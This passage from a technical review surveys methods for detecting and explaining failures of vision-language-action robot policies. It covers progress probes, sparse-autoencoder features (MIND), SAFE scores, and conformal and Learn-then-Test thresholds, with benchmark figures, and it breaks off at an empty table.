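Over whole rollouts, the progress score did better than SAFE-MLP on all four corruptions. On single readings, it did better on blur and noise but worse on color shifts and black squares. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that under color shifts and black squares, the robot can still see enough of the scene to keep advancing for a while, until its errors add up. When they instead trained SAFE on all four corruptions but only three of the six tasks, it did better than the progress score on the other three tasks, at 0.917 per rollout compared with 0.851.

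These figures measure how well the monitor detects corrupted images, not task failures, because a corrupted rollout counts as a case to detect even if the robot finishes the task. A monitor that stopped every robot with a smudged lens would score well, even if many of those robots could have finished the task.

The result may also have little to do with progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues observed that the predicted progress stops advancing as soon as the corruption begins, before the robot has had time to fall behind. The probe reads an early layer, where the hidden states are still close to the image features, so blur may shift its output directly. The score can still be useful as a warning, but it would then detect unfamiliar images rather than measure how far the task has come.

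### Elapsed time is not completion

The label 1 − *t*/*T* measures how much of a demonstration's time is left, not how much of its work, which Bhardwaj and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Time and work usually progress together in a successful demonstration, but *UR-VC* (2026), which corrects such labels for training robots, describes two ways they can differ.

Time always moves forward in a demonstration, but the work may stall or go backward. If the person steering the arm drops the bowl and picks it up again, the labels keep falling throughout. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that an achievement the robot later loses gets no label of its own. The probe therefore has no training examples in which the label rises when the bowl falls out of the gripper. Its reading may still rise because the scene looks like an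 earlier one, but the training does not ensure this.

The same situation can have different labels in different demonstrations. Suppose one person closes the gripper on the bowl at step 60 of 120, and another hesitates and closes it at step 150 of 200. The labels are 0.50 and 0.25 for the same state of the table. If the two cases look alike to the probe, its best prediction is about 0.375, which is off by 0.125 for each, or half the example threshold. *UR-VC* reduces this error by finding similar-looking moments in many demonstrations and combining their labels.

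Training only on time labels can leave a model poor at telling success from failure, as an experiment by Liang and colleagues shows. They trained one version of Robometer only on the progress labels of successful LIBERO demonstrations. On unseen tasks, its final progress estimate averaged only 0.11 higher for successful rollouts than for failed ones. Also training it to judge which of two videos shows the better attempt raised the gap to 0.22, and adding failed rollouts to those comparisons raised it to 0.46. Some comparisons used demonstrations played partly backward, with progress labels that fall again, which gave the model examples of work being undone. The Progress Probe has no comparable examples because it learns only from successes.

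*SARM* (2025) keeps the time labels but applies them separately to each stage of a task. Its label for completed work in stage *k* is

*y* = *P*ₖ₋₁ + *a*ₖ · (*t* − *s*ₖ)/(*e*ₖ − *s*ₖ)

where *s*ₖ and *e*ₖ are the steps at which the stage begins and ends in that demonstration, *a*ₖ is the stage's usual share of the task, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the sum of the shares of all earlier stages. If reaching for the bowl counts for half of the task, both people in the example get the label 0.5 at the moment the gripper closes, however long they hesitated. The cost is that someone or some program has to mark the stages in every demonstration, and the survey warns that mistakes in the marking carry over into the labels.

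*SARM* has one part that predicts the stage and another that estimates progress within it. A monitor with both outputs could report that the robot is stuck while grasping, which is more useful than a progress score of 0.35. It would also need far fewer labels than a monitor that tracks 236 atoms. Since a linear probe on MolmoBot identifies the stage with 92% accuracy, such a monitor could probably read the stage from hidden states too.

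## Detecting and explaining failures with named sparse features

In November 2026, Ahmed and colleagues published MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), a monitor that, unlike a progress score, can report what seems to have gone wrong. MIND splits each hidden state into a few active features, gives some of them names such as "bowl grasped", and computes its alarm score from only the named ones. When the alarm goes off, it lists the named features that raised the score most.

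### Splitting a hidden state into sparse features

A single number in a hidden state rarely has a meaning of its own, because a network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers. It spreads each quantity over several numbers, which also hold parts of other quantities. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to undo this mixing by rewriting the hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models, and several groups have since trained sparse autoencoders on VLAs.

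The encoder computes one number per feature from a hidden state *x*:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*Ax* + *a*)

*A* and *a* are trained weights, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a feature can be completely off. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state:

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *α*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, with *α*ᵢ = *γ*ᵢ*f*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *u*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *γ*ᵢ is a trained scale and *c* is a constant vector, so *α*ᵢ measures how strongly the feature is on. Training minimizes

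*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *α*ᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its activation. Suppose *λ* = 0.2, the hidden state is (0.9, 1.3), and there is one feature for each of the two numbers. A perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0 + 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44. Activations of 0.8 and 1.2 have a loss of 0.02 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.42, so training favors activations that are slightly too small. If the first number were 0.05, the loss would be lowest with its feature off. The second term sets most features to zero in this way.

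For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues trained the autoencoder without labels on hidden states from layer 20. It learned 16,384 features, four times the hidden state's dimension, and about 50 are active at a time. The autoencoder runs on each token separately, so a feature can be active on a word of the instruction and inactive on an image patch.

On LIBERO-Spatial, the reconstruction missed 22% of the variation in the hidden states of rollouts from new starting positions. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested whether such losses matter by replacing a policy's hidden states with the reconstructions while it ran. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to almost zero at three of the four layers they tried, although the reconstructions missed at most 9% of the variation. π0.5 still succeeded in at least 95% of rollouts.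 Jin and colleagues suggest that small errors push OpenVLA's outputs into the wrong bins and then add up. MIND only reads the hidden states, so it can't disturb the robot in this way, but its features may leave out details that OpenVLA needs to move correctly.

### Names that must hold on new rollouts

Ahmed and colleagues fixed a list of concepts before examining any features. State concepts describe the present situation, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the coming movement, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator supplies the concepts' true values. On the real robot, these values come from the arm's joints, the hand's sensors and outlines of the objects in the camera images.

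A feature fires when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction (0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3) of the highest value it reached in training. Two numbers then measure how well a concept fits it:

precision = the share of the feature's firings during which the concept is true

recall = the share of the concept's true cases in which the feature fires

A feature can be named after a concept only if its precision for that concept is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05, and it has fired at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall. For example, suppose the gripper is about to close in 400 recorded cases, and a feature fires 100 times, 94 of them in those cases. Its precision is 0.94 and its recall is 94/400 = 0.235, so it can be named "gripper closing next".

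The name must then pass the same test on other rollouts. The feature must also fire in at least five of these rollouts, with no more than half of its firings coming from any one rollout. For OpenVLA, the autoencoder and the names came from nine tasks per suite and 12 of the 20 starting positions. The test used the other eight starting positions and the tenth task.

In the explanations, a concept is very probably true when its named feature fires, but it may also be true when the feature doesn't fire. The recall floor is so low that a feature can keep its name while missing 95% of the cases. Several features often share a concept, which helps, but a feature that doesn't fire is still weaker evidence than one that does.

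On OpenVLA, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names at the new starting positions. The same rule produced no names when applied to individual neurons or to an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA. On π0.5 in simulation, the features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for the raw numbers in the hidden state.

On the real robot, the features of π0.5's vision-language backbone covered 14 concepts on one task and 6 on another. Linear probes on the same backbone read every concept on the list, with a median AUROC above 0.99. MIND also needs the same labels as a probe to name its features. Ahmed and colleagues compare their monitor with one that reads the full hidden state but not with one that keeps the same records for linear probes, so the results don't show that the autoencoder is necessary.

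### A record of each feature

At every step, MIND stores five numbers for each named feature. The first is 1 if the feature is on at any token and 0 otherwise. The next three are averages of that number over the last 4, 16 and 64 steps, which measure how much of that time the feature was on. The fifth is the switching rate, the share of the last 16 steps at which the feature turned on or off. If "arm going down next" flickers on and off at every step while the arm hovers over the table, its 16-step average is 0.5 but its switching rate is 1.

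All these numbers form a vector *z*ₜ, and the score is a weighted sum:

*s*ₜ = *w* · *z*ₜ + *w*₀

MIND fits the weights *w* by logistic regression on successful and failed rollouts, so unlike the Progress Probe, it needs examples of failure. Frames from successful rollouts are negative examples, and frames from failed rollouts are positive examples only from the failure onset on, because the robot may have been doing fine until then.

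MIND defines the failure onset as the earlier of two steps:

- the last step at which the robot drops the object
- the step by which 90% of the successful training rollouts had reached the first stage that the failed rollout never reaches

Suppose 90% of the successful rollouts have grasped the bowl by step 60. If the gripper in another rollout closes on air at step 40 and never grasps the bowl, the failure onset is still step 60. An alarm at step 50 would count as before the failure, and one at step 70 would count as only 10 steps late, although it came 30 steps after the mistake. This definition takes less work and is more consistent than marking onsets by hand, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did, but it can make a monitor look faster than it is.

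An alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. The threshold is set so that 5% of the successful training rollouts would set off an alarm. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the averages and the switching rate, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on LIBERO-Object and from 0.92 to 0.79 on LIBERO-Goal, so a feature's history provides much of the signal.

### From the score to an explanation

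Because the score is a weighted sum, MIND can split it exactly:

*s*ₜ − *s̄* = Σ *w*ⱼ(*z*ₜⱼ − *z̄*ⱼ)

where *z̄* is the average record over the frames of successful rollouts and *s̄* is its score. Adding up the terms of all features with the same name gives that concept's contribution. With invented numbers, suppose the 64-step average of "bowl grasped" is usually 0.4 and has a weight of −3. If the feature never came on, it contributes −3 × (0 − 0.4) = 1.2. If the average for "gripper closing next" is usually 0.1, is now 0.5 and has a weight of 2, it contributes 0.8. With everything else at its usual value, the score is exactly 2.0 above average, and the missing grasp accounts for 60% of the difference.

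Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the explanations with a toy version of the bowl task that has six features. While the arm is still coming down, the activations are:

| Concept | Kind | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | State | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | State | 0 |
| Gripper closing next | Decision | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | State | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | State | 0 |
| Arm going down next | Decision | 0.5 |

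MIND reports an early closure decision when the feature "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near the bowl" is off, and "bowl grasped" never comes on later. A person watching the robot would see the gripper close short of the bowl, but couldn't tell whether the policy had estimated the bowl's position incorrectly or had closed the gripper too soon.

The example depends on a feature being inactive, so it works only if "gripper near the bowl" reliably fires when the gripper is near the bowl. The split also compares every frame with one average over whole successful rollouts. A missing grasp therefore raises the score as much at step 5, before any robot has grasped anything, as at step 150, and the other features have to offset this.

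A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, turns the result into a short note. It receives only text from the monitor: the instruction, the periods in which each concept was on, the step at which the alarm was raised, what a successful rollout would have shown by then, and the concepts that contributed most to the alarm.

### How many failures it detects

The table gives AUROC over whole rollouts and, in brackets, the share of successful rollouts that set off a false alarm. LingBot-VLA is a policy with an action expert, and here it controls two arms in simulation.

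| Policy and task | Full hidden state | Named features | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) | 0.93 (9%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) | 0.97 (2%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) | |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) | |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) | |
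| π0.5 on a real arm, pot and lid | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) | 0.84 (13%) |
| π0.5 on a real arm, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) | 0.70 (13%) |

For π0.5 in simulation, 0.991 against 0.988 is a tie. The test had 77 failures and 88 successes, so the false alarms amount to about three rollouts against five. The named features raised the alarm sooner, at a median of 10 steps after failure onset instead of 25, and caught 99% of failures instead of 95%. However, this result comes from a score based on decision trees, and the exact split into contributions applies only to the weighted sum. The version of the monitor with the best detection figure therefore lacks the exact explanation.

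*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026), an independent test, also found that sparse features and the ordinary hidden state predict failure about equally well. Rogers, Lin and Brown ran OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks and predicted the outcome of each rollout during the rollout. The AUROC was 0.81 with sparse features and 0.80 with the hidden state. Splitting the hidden state into sparse features therefore seems to lose little information about failure, but it doesn't add any either.

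Ahmed and colleagues scored LingBot-VLA only on the opening frames of each rollout, so that rollout length could not reveal which rollouts failed. They don't describe doing this for LIBERO, so the near-perfect scores there may partly reflect the greater length of failed rollouts. MIND still detects more than elapsed time, since its alarms came well before those of a rule based on length alone.

Because the monitor reads only the opening frames, it can miss signs of failure that appear later. In the pot task, where both arms have to lift a pot, 58 of the 91 failures happened after both arms had grasped it, later than the frames the monitor read, so an AUROC of 0.58 is about what one would expect. In the bell task, every failure ended with the arm short of the bell, so the opening frames contained more to detect.

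### Pots and cups on a real arm

In the hardware tests, a Franka arm with a six-joint hand tried to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, and failed 11 of 19 attempts. It also tried to stack two cups inside a third, and failed 14 of 22. Neither the main version of the monitor nor the one that used the full hidden state was clearly better than guessing on either task.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of its frames show the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA in simulation. To check whether the small number of attempts could be responsible, they trained the OpenVLA monitor on equally few rollouts, and its median AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. This supports their explanation, although the real camera images and the different policy could also play a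 part.

The figures of 0.84 and 0.70 are probably too optimistic because they come from the best of several variants. The variants were fixed in advance, but nobody could have known then which would do best. On the stove, the best variant averaged three kinds of score. On the cups, it used separate scores for the image, instruction and robot-state tokens. The variant that did best on OpenVLA reached only 0.68 and 0.43 on the real arm.

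The best stove monitor caught 8 of the 11 failures, with one false alarm in eight successes. Its median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The best cup monitor caught 8 of 14 failures. It caught all six on the second cup but none of the four on the first. Those four attempts stopped before reaching any state that the monitor had learned to associate with failure.

### Clamping a feature while the robot moves

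To test whether the policy acts through a decision feature, Ahmed and colleagues clamped the feature, holding its activation at 1.5 times its highest value in training while the robot moved.

In OpenVLA rollouts of the unseen tasks, clamping one feature worked for 12 of the 14 motion concepts tested. It raised the share of steps that moved the arm in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92, and the arm moved 5 to 22 centimeters that way within 20 steps. Clamping other features to the same multiple, or pushing in a random direction, never raised the share by more than 0.08. The other two concepts were both downward movements. One feature was too weak for these, but combining the features for "down" raised the share to 1.00. A direction fitted with labels worked about as well as a single feature.

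On π0.5, clamping a feature moved the arm along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. Clamping the feature for movement along +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features gave a share of 0.48. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal in directions from supervised probes, so the naming rule isn't the cause. They conclude that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions and that the name still identifies the correct quantity.

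Flow matching might explain the reversal, because it produces a movement by repeatedly correcting a draft. If the feature tracks how far the draft already goes along +x, then raising it artificially would make the next correction point along −x. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test this, but on the real robot they found that more than half of the variation in the action expert's last pass was a copy of the movement. If this explanation is right, the feature would describe the draft more than the decision behind it. This wouldn't affect the alarm, but it would weaken explanations that refer to what the policy "decided".

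The clamping test also covers only decision concepts, while explanations often rely on state concepts such as "bowl grasped". Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on state concepts in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They pushed π0.5's vision-language backbone along a feature that is usually on when the gripper is above an object, just before a grasp. The robot then hovered over the object and didn't pick it up. When they pushed the backbone along a feature for carrying an object to its destination, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight there. Both features changed the robot's behavior in the expected direction, but many others that looked just as clear had weak or unpredictable effects.

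### Whether the explanations are right

The notes are fairly faithful to the monitor's record. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and motion matched the record, and it described 11 of 12 successful rollouts as normal. The record itself may be wrong about the world, though. Ahmed and colleagues also had the model choose the type of failure, such as a bowl that the robot never grasped, and compared the choice with the simulator's:

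| Suite | Failures | Right type in the note | Right type from a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| LIBERO-Object | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 48 | 15 | 16 |

The fixed rule uses the same record without a language model. The language model's prompt included the rule's answer, which the model kept in 41 of the 48 cases, so the model added readable sentences but no accuracy. For π0.5 in simulation, the failure type was correct for about a third of the failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages that distinguish the types of failure. A longer list might help, but they also found that a linear readout cannot separate those stages in π0.5's action expert.

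In one failed rollout of the bowl task, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The largest share of the evidence, 32%, came from features that are on in every ordinary frame but had turned off. MIND adds these up on a separate line because they don't correspond to any particular concept, so about a third of the alarm had no specific explanation. Another 30% came from the decision to close the gripper, and "bowl grasped" never came on. The resulting note, that the gripper had tried to close five times without a lasting grip, is useful to an engineer.

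On the real stove task, the type of failure could be determined from the labels in 8 cases, and the note was right in 3 of them. It mostly mistook failures to grasp the lid for failures to place it, because features for holding the lid had fired briefly. Either those features were imprecise or the policy itself wrongly represented the lid as held, and the note repeated the error either way.

Rogers and colleagues look for features whose strongest activations occur in rollouts that mostly fail, rather than starting from a fixed list of concepts. A vision-language model then describes the corresponding video clips. One feature activated most strongly when the arm had almost stopped next to the object it was supposed to move. Of the 30 rollouts in which it was strongest, 29 failed. These rollouts came from four different tasks, which makes it less likely that the feature merely recognized a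 hard task. Across 12 combinations of feature and task, the descriptions identified the right clips with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. One description scored only 0.42, so a person would still have to check the descriptions before relying on them.

### Are most features memorized?

MIND relies on each feature having the same meaning in every rollout. Swann and colleagues had concluded in March 2026 that this is rarely true. They separated general features from memorized ones, which respond only to particular scenes or demonstrations, using four statistics: how many times a feature turns on per episode, how many episodes it appears in, how strong it is and how long it stays on. They labeled 15 general and 15 memorized features by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

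The classifier labeled 97% of π0.5's features as memorized after training on LIBERO, and 89% after training on DROID, a larger and more varied collection of real-robot recordings. It labeled 99.6% of OpenVLA's features as memorized, but that figure needs extra caution because Swann and colleagues name a version trained on LIBERO-Spatial while analyzing recordings from LIBERO-Goal. If these figures are right, a monitor that uses arbitrary features would mostly respond to familiar demonstrations, and the features might not activate in a new kitchen, where failures are most likely.

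They also admit that their method undercounts general features. One feature was active whenever the arm was in its starting position, in 73% of the episodes, but the classifier labeled it memorized because it came on only once per episode. Another fired when the robot grasped a lid, whether metal, glass or paper. The classifier labeled this one memorized too, because lids are rare in DROID.

Ahmed and colleagues reply that the result depends on how one builds the autoencoder and names its features. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector and had a person name each feature by looking at the episodes in which it fired. MIND keeps the tokens separate and tests each name on new rollouts.

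*Not All Features Are Created Equal* supports the point about averaging, at least for π0.5. Replacing hidden states in the model's action expert with the output of a sparse autoencoder that had averaged the action tokens cut the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstruction error was below 5%. Swann and colleagues averaged because storing separate tokens would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for one layer of their DROID recordings. They also tried keeping the words separate while averaging each camera image, but the resulting features were harder to interpret.

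The share of features classified as memorized also depends on the method. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) added three statistics about the future to the original four, and a third category for features that predict what comes next. It classified 64% of the features in π0.5's visual stream and 44% of those in its action stream as memorized. For another policy, X-VLA, the figures were 99% and 37%. These categories also come from a classifier trained on hand-labeled examples, so the percentages don't measure memorization directly.

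The reply from Ahmed and colleagues shows that general features exist, but not that most features are general. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of the 16,384 features (less than 0.4%) kept a name for a state or decision. The rest aren't necessarily memorized, since they may represent something that wasn't on the list of names. A monitor can work with a few dozen reliable features, so the two findings are compatible.

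The test on new rollouts is also easier than it sounds because, as Swann and colleagues point out, all ten tasks in LIBERO-Spatial share one scene, and so do the ten in LIBERO-Object. If a feature's name still fits on the tenth task, it has held for a new instruction but with the same table and furniture, so it might still fail in an unfamiliar room. Swann and colleagues propose a monitor that uses memorized features to warn when a policy is relying on a memorized demonstration, but they have not built one.

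## Setting the alarm and judging what it is worth

A monitor that ranks steps well still needs a well-chosen threshold. Mahato and Ren set theirs at the 95th percentile of the scores from OpenVLA rollouts with undisturbed camera images. Their best probe, with an AUROC of 0.972, then raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per rollout. OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 rollouts with undisturbed images, so some of these warnings may have been justified. Still, a person who had to check the robot three times per task would soon switch the monitor off.

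This threshold limits the share of individual steps that score too high. The false-positive rate is calculated over whole rollouts, which can have hundreds of steps, so the threshold should be set using whole rollouts too.

### A failure score without a name

*SAFE* (2025) offers a score and a way to set its threshold. The score is a single number learned from the hidden states of the policy's last layer, and no part of it represents a concept such as "bowl grasped". The idea came from plotting the hidden states of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates movements as tokens, on ten long LIBERO tasks. States from failing rollouts of different tasks fell into the same region. In one rollout, the states entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

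The simpler version, SAFE-MLP, adds up one number per step:

*s*ₜ = *σ*(*g*(*e*₁)) + … + *σ*(*g*(*e*ₜ))

Here *e*ₜ is the hidden state at step *t*, *g* is a small network and *σ* is the sigmoid function, so each step adds between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

*L* = Σ [*y* · Σₜ(*t* − *s*ₜ) + (1 − *y*) · Σₜ*s*ₜ]

where the outer sum runs over rollouts and *y* is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one. The loss is lowest when every step of a failure adds 1 and every step of a success adds 0.

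The score never falls, even if the robot recovers. It also grows in healthy rollouts, because the network's output is never exactly 0. If each step adds 0.1, the score is 10 after 100 steps and 20 after 200, so a fixed threshold of 15 would stop a robot just for being slow. SAFE-LSTM, the version with a memory, outputs a number between 0 and 1 that can fall.

Both versions need only one label per rollout, so labeling takes little effort. But if the robot drops the bowl at step 150, the 149 ordinary steps before the drop also count as failing in the training data. Park, Li and colleagues argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that applying one label to every step obscures brief failure signals.

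On tasks outside the training set, SAFE-MLP had an average AUROC of 0.78 over four combinations of policy and benchmark. The best competitor, which measures whether a hidden state is closer to stored successes or to stored failures, reached 0.74. OpenVLA's own confidence, measured from the probabilities of its chosen action bins, was close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.54. Drawing ten movements from the policy and measuring how much they differ worked better, and for π0 on unseen LIBERO tasks the spread of the gripper commands slightly beat SAFE-MLP. However, drawing ten samples made each computation take 1.52 times as long for π0 and 2.21 times as long for π0-FAST.

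### Setting the threshold from successes

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold so that at most a share *α* of successful rollouts sets off an alarm. In its simplest form, an engineer collects *n* successful rollouts that the monitor has not trained on and notes the highest score in each. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest of these scores, with

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

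With 19 rollouts and *α* = 0.1, *k* is 18. If the next successful rollout is of the same kind as the other 19, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10%. This chance does not depend on how the scores are distributed or on how good the monitor is.

The argument depends on having enough rollouts. With 12 successes and *α* = 0.05, *k* is 13, but there are only 12 scores, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

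*SAFE* uses a version in which the threshold changes over time:

*δ*ₜ = *μ*ₜ + *h*ₜ

*μ*ₜ is the average score of the successful calibration rollouts at step *t*, and *h*ₜ is a margin calculated so that a new success stays below the threshold at every step with probability 1 − *α*. This threshold suits a score that keeps growing, but it works less well when successful rollouts differ greatly in length, because step 100 may be the end of one rollout and the middle of another.

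Conformal calibration doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch failures, because it uses only successful rollouts. A monitor that output random numbers would also meet the false-alarm guarantee. With *α* = 0.1, it would stop about 10% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The guarantee also assumes that calibration rollouts and later rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order from the same mix of tasks and conditions. This assumption fails when the robot moves to a new kitchen.

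### Detectors that train on no failures

Failed rollouts are hard to collect and sometimes dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that, like the Progress Probe, does not need them. It combines two scores, only one of which is computed from hidden states.

The hidden-state score measures how unusual the last-layer vector *f* is compared with the policy's training data. At each token position, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance

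*d* = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average vector in the training data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together. A deviation counts for less in directions where the training data vary a lot. In one dimension, a deviation of 4 gives a distance of (4/2)² = 4 if the standard deviation is 2, but (4/0.5)² = 64 if it is 0.5. The score is the largest distance at any position.

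Flow matching starts from random noise, which changes the hidden states even when the images are identical. Seligmann and colleagues draw the noise once and reuse it at every step, so that any change in the score comes from the robot's observations.

The other score measures how much consecutive plans disagree. If a robot executes only the first part of an action chunk, the rest overlaps in time with the start of the next chunk. The score is the difference between the two plans where they overlap, relative to the hand's speed, averaged over time because a single change of plan is normal. An alarm goes off when either score crosses its own conformal threshold. If each threshold allowed 5% false alarms, the two together could produce up to 10%.

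Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real-robot tasks with two policies, one of them π0.5, and about 80 rollouts per policy. On a high-precision task with blocks, comparing π0.5's plans reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.95, against 0.73 for the hidden-state score and 0.81 for the combination. On a task with cups, the figures were 0.60, 0.58 and 0.63, in the same order. The combination is not always better than its parts, but it protects against choosing the wrong one for a task. Both methods might miss a robot that smoothly delivers the wrong bowl, since its plans agree with each other and the scene may look familiar.

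### Training on the frames before the mistake

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a detector called VLA-TuG. Co-authors Lu and Scheutz had also worked on the probes for symbolic states in OpenVLA. VLA-TuG outputs a failure score and a guess at the kind of failure, but it doesn't read atoms.

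It takes its input from one layer of the vision-language backbone, layer 18 in π0.5 or layer 16 in GR00T N1.7. At each step, it separately averages the tokens of the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the three averages into a vector of 6,144 numbers. A recurrent network with 256 units keeps a memory of earlier steps, and small networks attached to it produce the outputs.

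The main change from SAFE is in the labels. Podolinsky and colleagues suspected that a detector trained on frames after a mistake would learn what a failed rollout looks like, whereas a useful alarm has to come earlier. They therefore label every step up to the failure onset as failing and leave later steps out of training. On LIBERO-X, a benchmark of varied LIBERO tasks, the three other labeling schemes they tried reduced early detection by 24 to 50% on average. On the ten long LIBERO tasks, the difference was often within the variation between test splits.

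These labels, like SAFE's, mark the first frame of a failed rollout as failing even though the robot has barely moved. A network can fit them by recognizing tasks or scenes in which the policy usually fails, which may not help much on a new task.

The simulated data consist of 3,180 rollouts, 2,180 of them from GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-X, where 58% failed. Another 399 rollouts come from a real Kinova arm on eight tasks. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, used the videos to label the failure onset and one of ten failure modes, such as a wrong object, a failed grasp or a stuck robot. The labels cost about one cent per failed rollout.

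The predicted failure modes are only a rough guide. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, VLA-TuG picked the right mode in 20 to 26% of cases, averaged over seven classes after merging rare ones, compared with 14% for guessing. The right mode was among its top three in 56 to 60% of cases, compared with 43% for guessing. On unseen real-robot tasks with five classes, its first choice was right in 21.7% of cases, hardly better than the 20% for guessing.

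### Counting only early alarms

Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the onset. The early true-positive rate, TPRₑ, is the share of failures detected in this way. They plot it against the false-positive rate (FPR) and take the area under the curve up to an FPR of 40%, because a monitor that stops more successful rollouts than that would be impractical. Dividing the area by the width of this range gives a score from 0 to 100.

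The scale is easy to misread, because 50 doesn't mean guessing here. Suppose a detector's early detections only match its false alarms, so that at 10% false alarms it catches 10% of the failures early. The area is then

(1/0.4) · ∫₀^0.4 *x* d*x* = 0.08/0.4 = 0.20

or a score of 20. An alarm that went off at random moments would do even worse, because some of its alarms in failed rollouts would come after the onset.

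These are the scores on tasks that the detectors had not trained on:

| Setting | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long LIBERO tasks, π0.5 | 34.9 | 39.9 | 47.9 |
| Long LIBERO tasks, GR00T N1.7 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.4 | 42.3 | 40.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar parts | 41.2 | 46.2 | 47.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 30.1 | 23.5 | 39.0 |
| Real robot, new tasks | 25.1 | 20.2 | 25.8 |

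VLA-TuG's clearest advantage is on new skills, such as stacking when the training data contained no stacking. On the real robot, it leads SAFE-LSTM by only 0.7 points, while the scores have standard deviations of 11.6 and 18.8 across test splits. If the labeled onsets are moved one second later, SAFE-LSTM scores higher. Both detectors score only a little above 20 on new real-robot tasks, compared with 47.6 for VLA-TuG on familiar ones, so neither gives much early warning on a new task.

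### Bounding false alarms and missed failures together

For safety, an operator would like a guarantee about failures as well as successes. Podolinsky and colleagues obtain one with Learn-then-Test, a statistical method that tests many candidate thresholds *h* and accepts a set Λ of them such that

P(FPR(*h*) ≤ *α* and TPRₑ(*h*) ≥ *β* for every *h* in Λ) ≥ 1 − *δ*

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every accepted threshold stops at most a share *α* of successful rollouts and catches at least a share *β* of failures by their onset. Podolinsky and colleagues chose *δ* = 0.1. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee covers only rollouts exchangeable with the calibration data.

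The method assumes that a threshold violates a target, then computes how likely the calibration results would be in that case. Suppose the target is *α* = 0.2 and there are 80 successful calibration rollouts. A threshold with a true false-positive rate of 20% would stop about 16 of them. It would stop 8 or fewer with probability 1.3%, and 6 or fewer with probability 0.18%. VLA-TuG's calibration requires a probability of at most 0.25%, because it searches the list of 181 thresholds from 40 starting points and divides *δ* among the 40 searches. The threshold therefore passes only if it stops 6 or fewer rollouts, or at most 7.5%. The same kind of test on the failed rollouts checks the target for early detection.

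A threshold must pass both tests. If several pass, the method picks the one with the most early detections, and if none passes, it sets no threshold.

Podolinsky and colleagues tried this in 14 runs on LIBERO-X with different sets of held-out tasks. The last two columns of the table give the share of certified runs in which each target held on unseen tasks.

| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs certified | False-alarm target held | Early-detection target held |
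|---|---|---|---|---|
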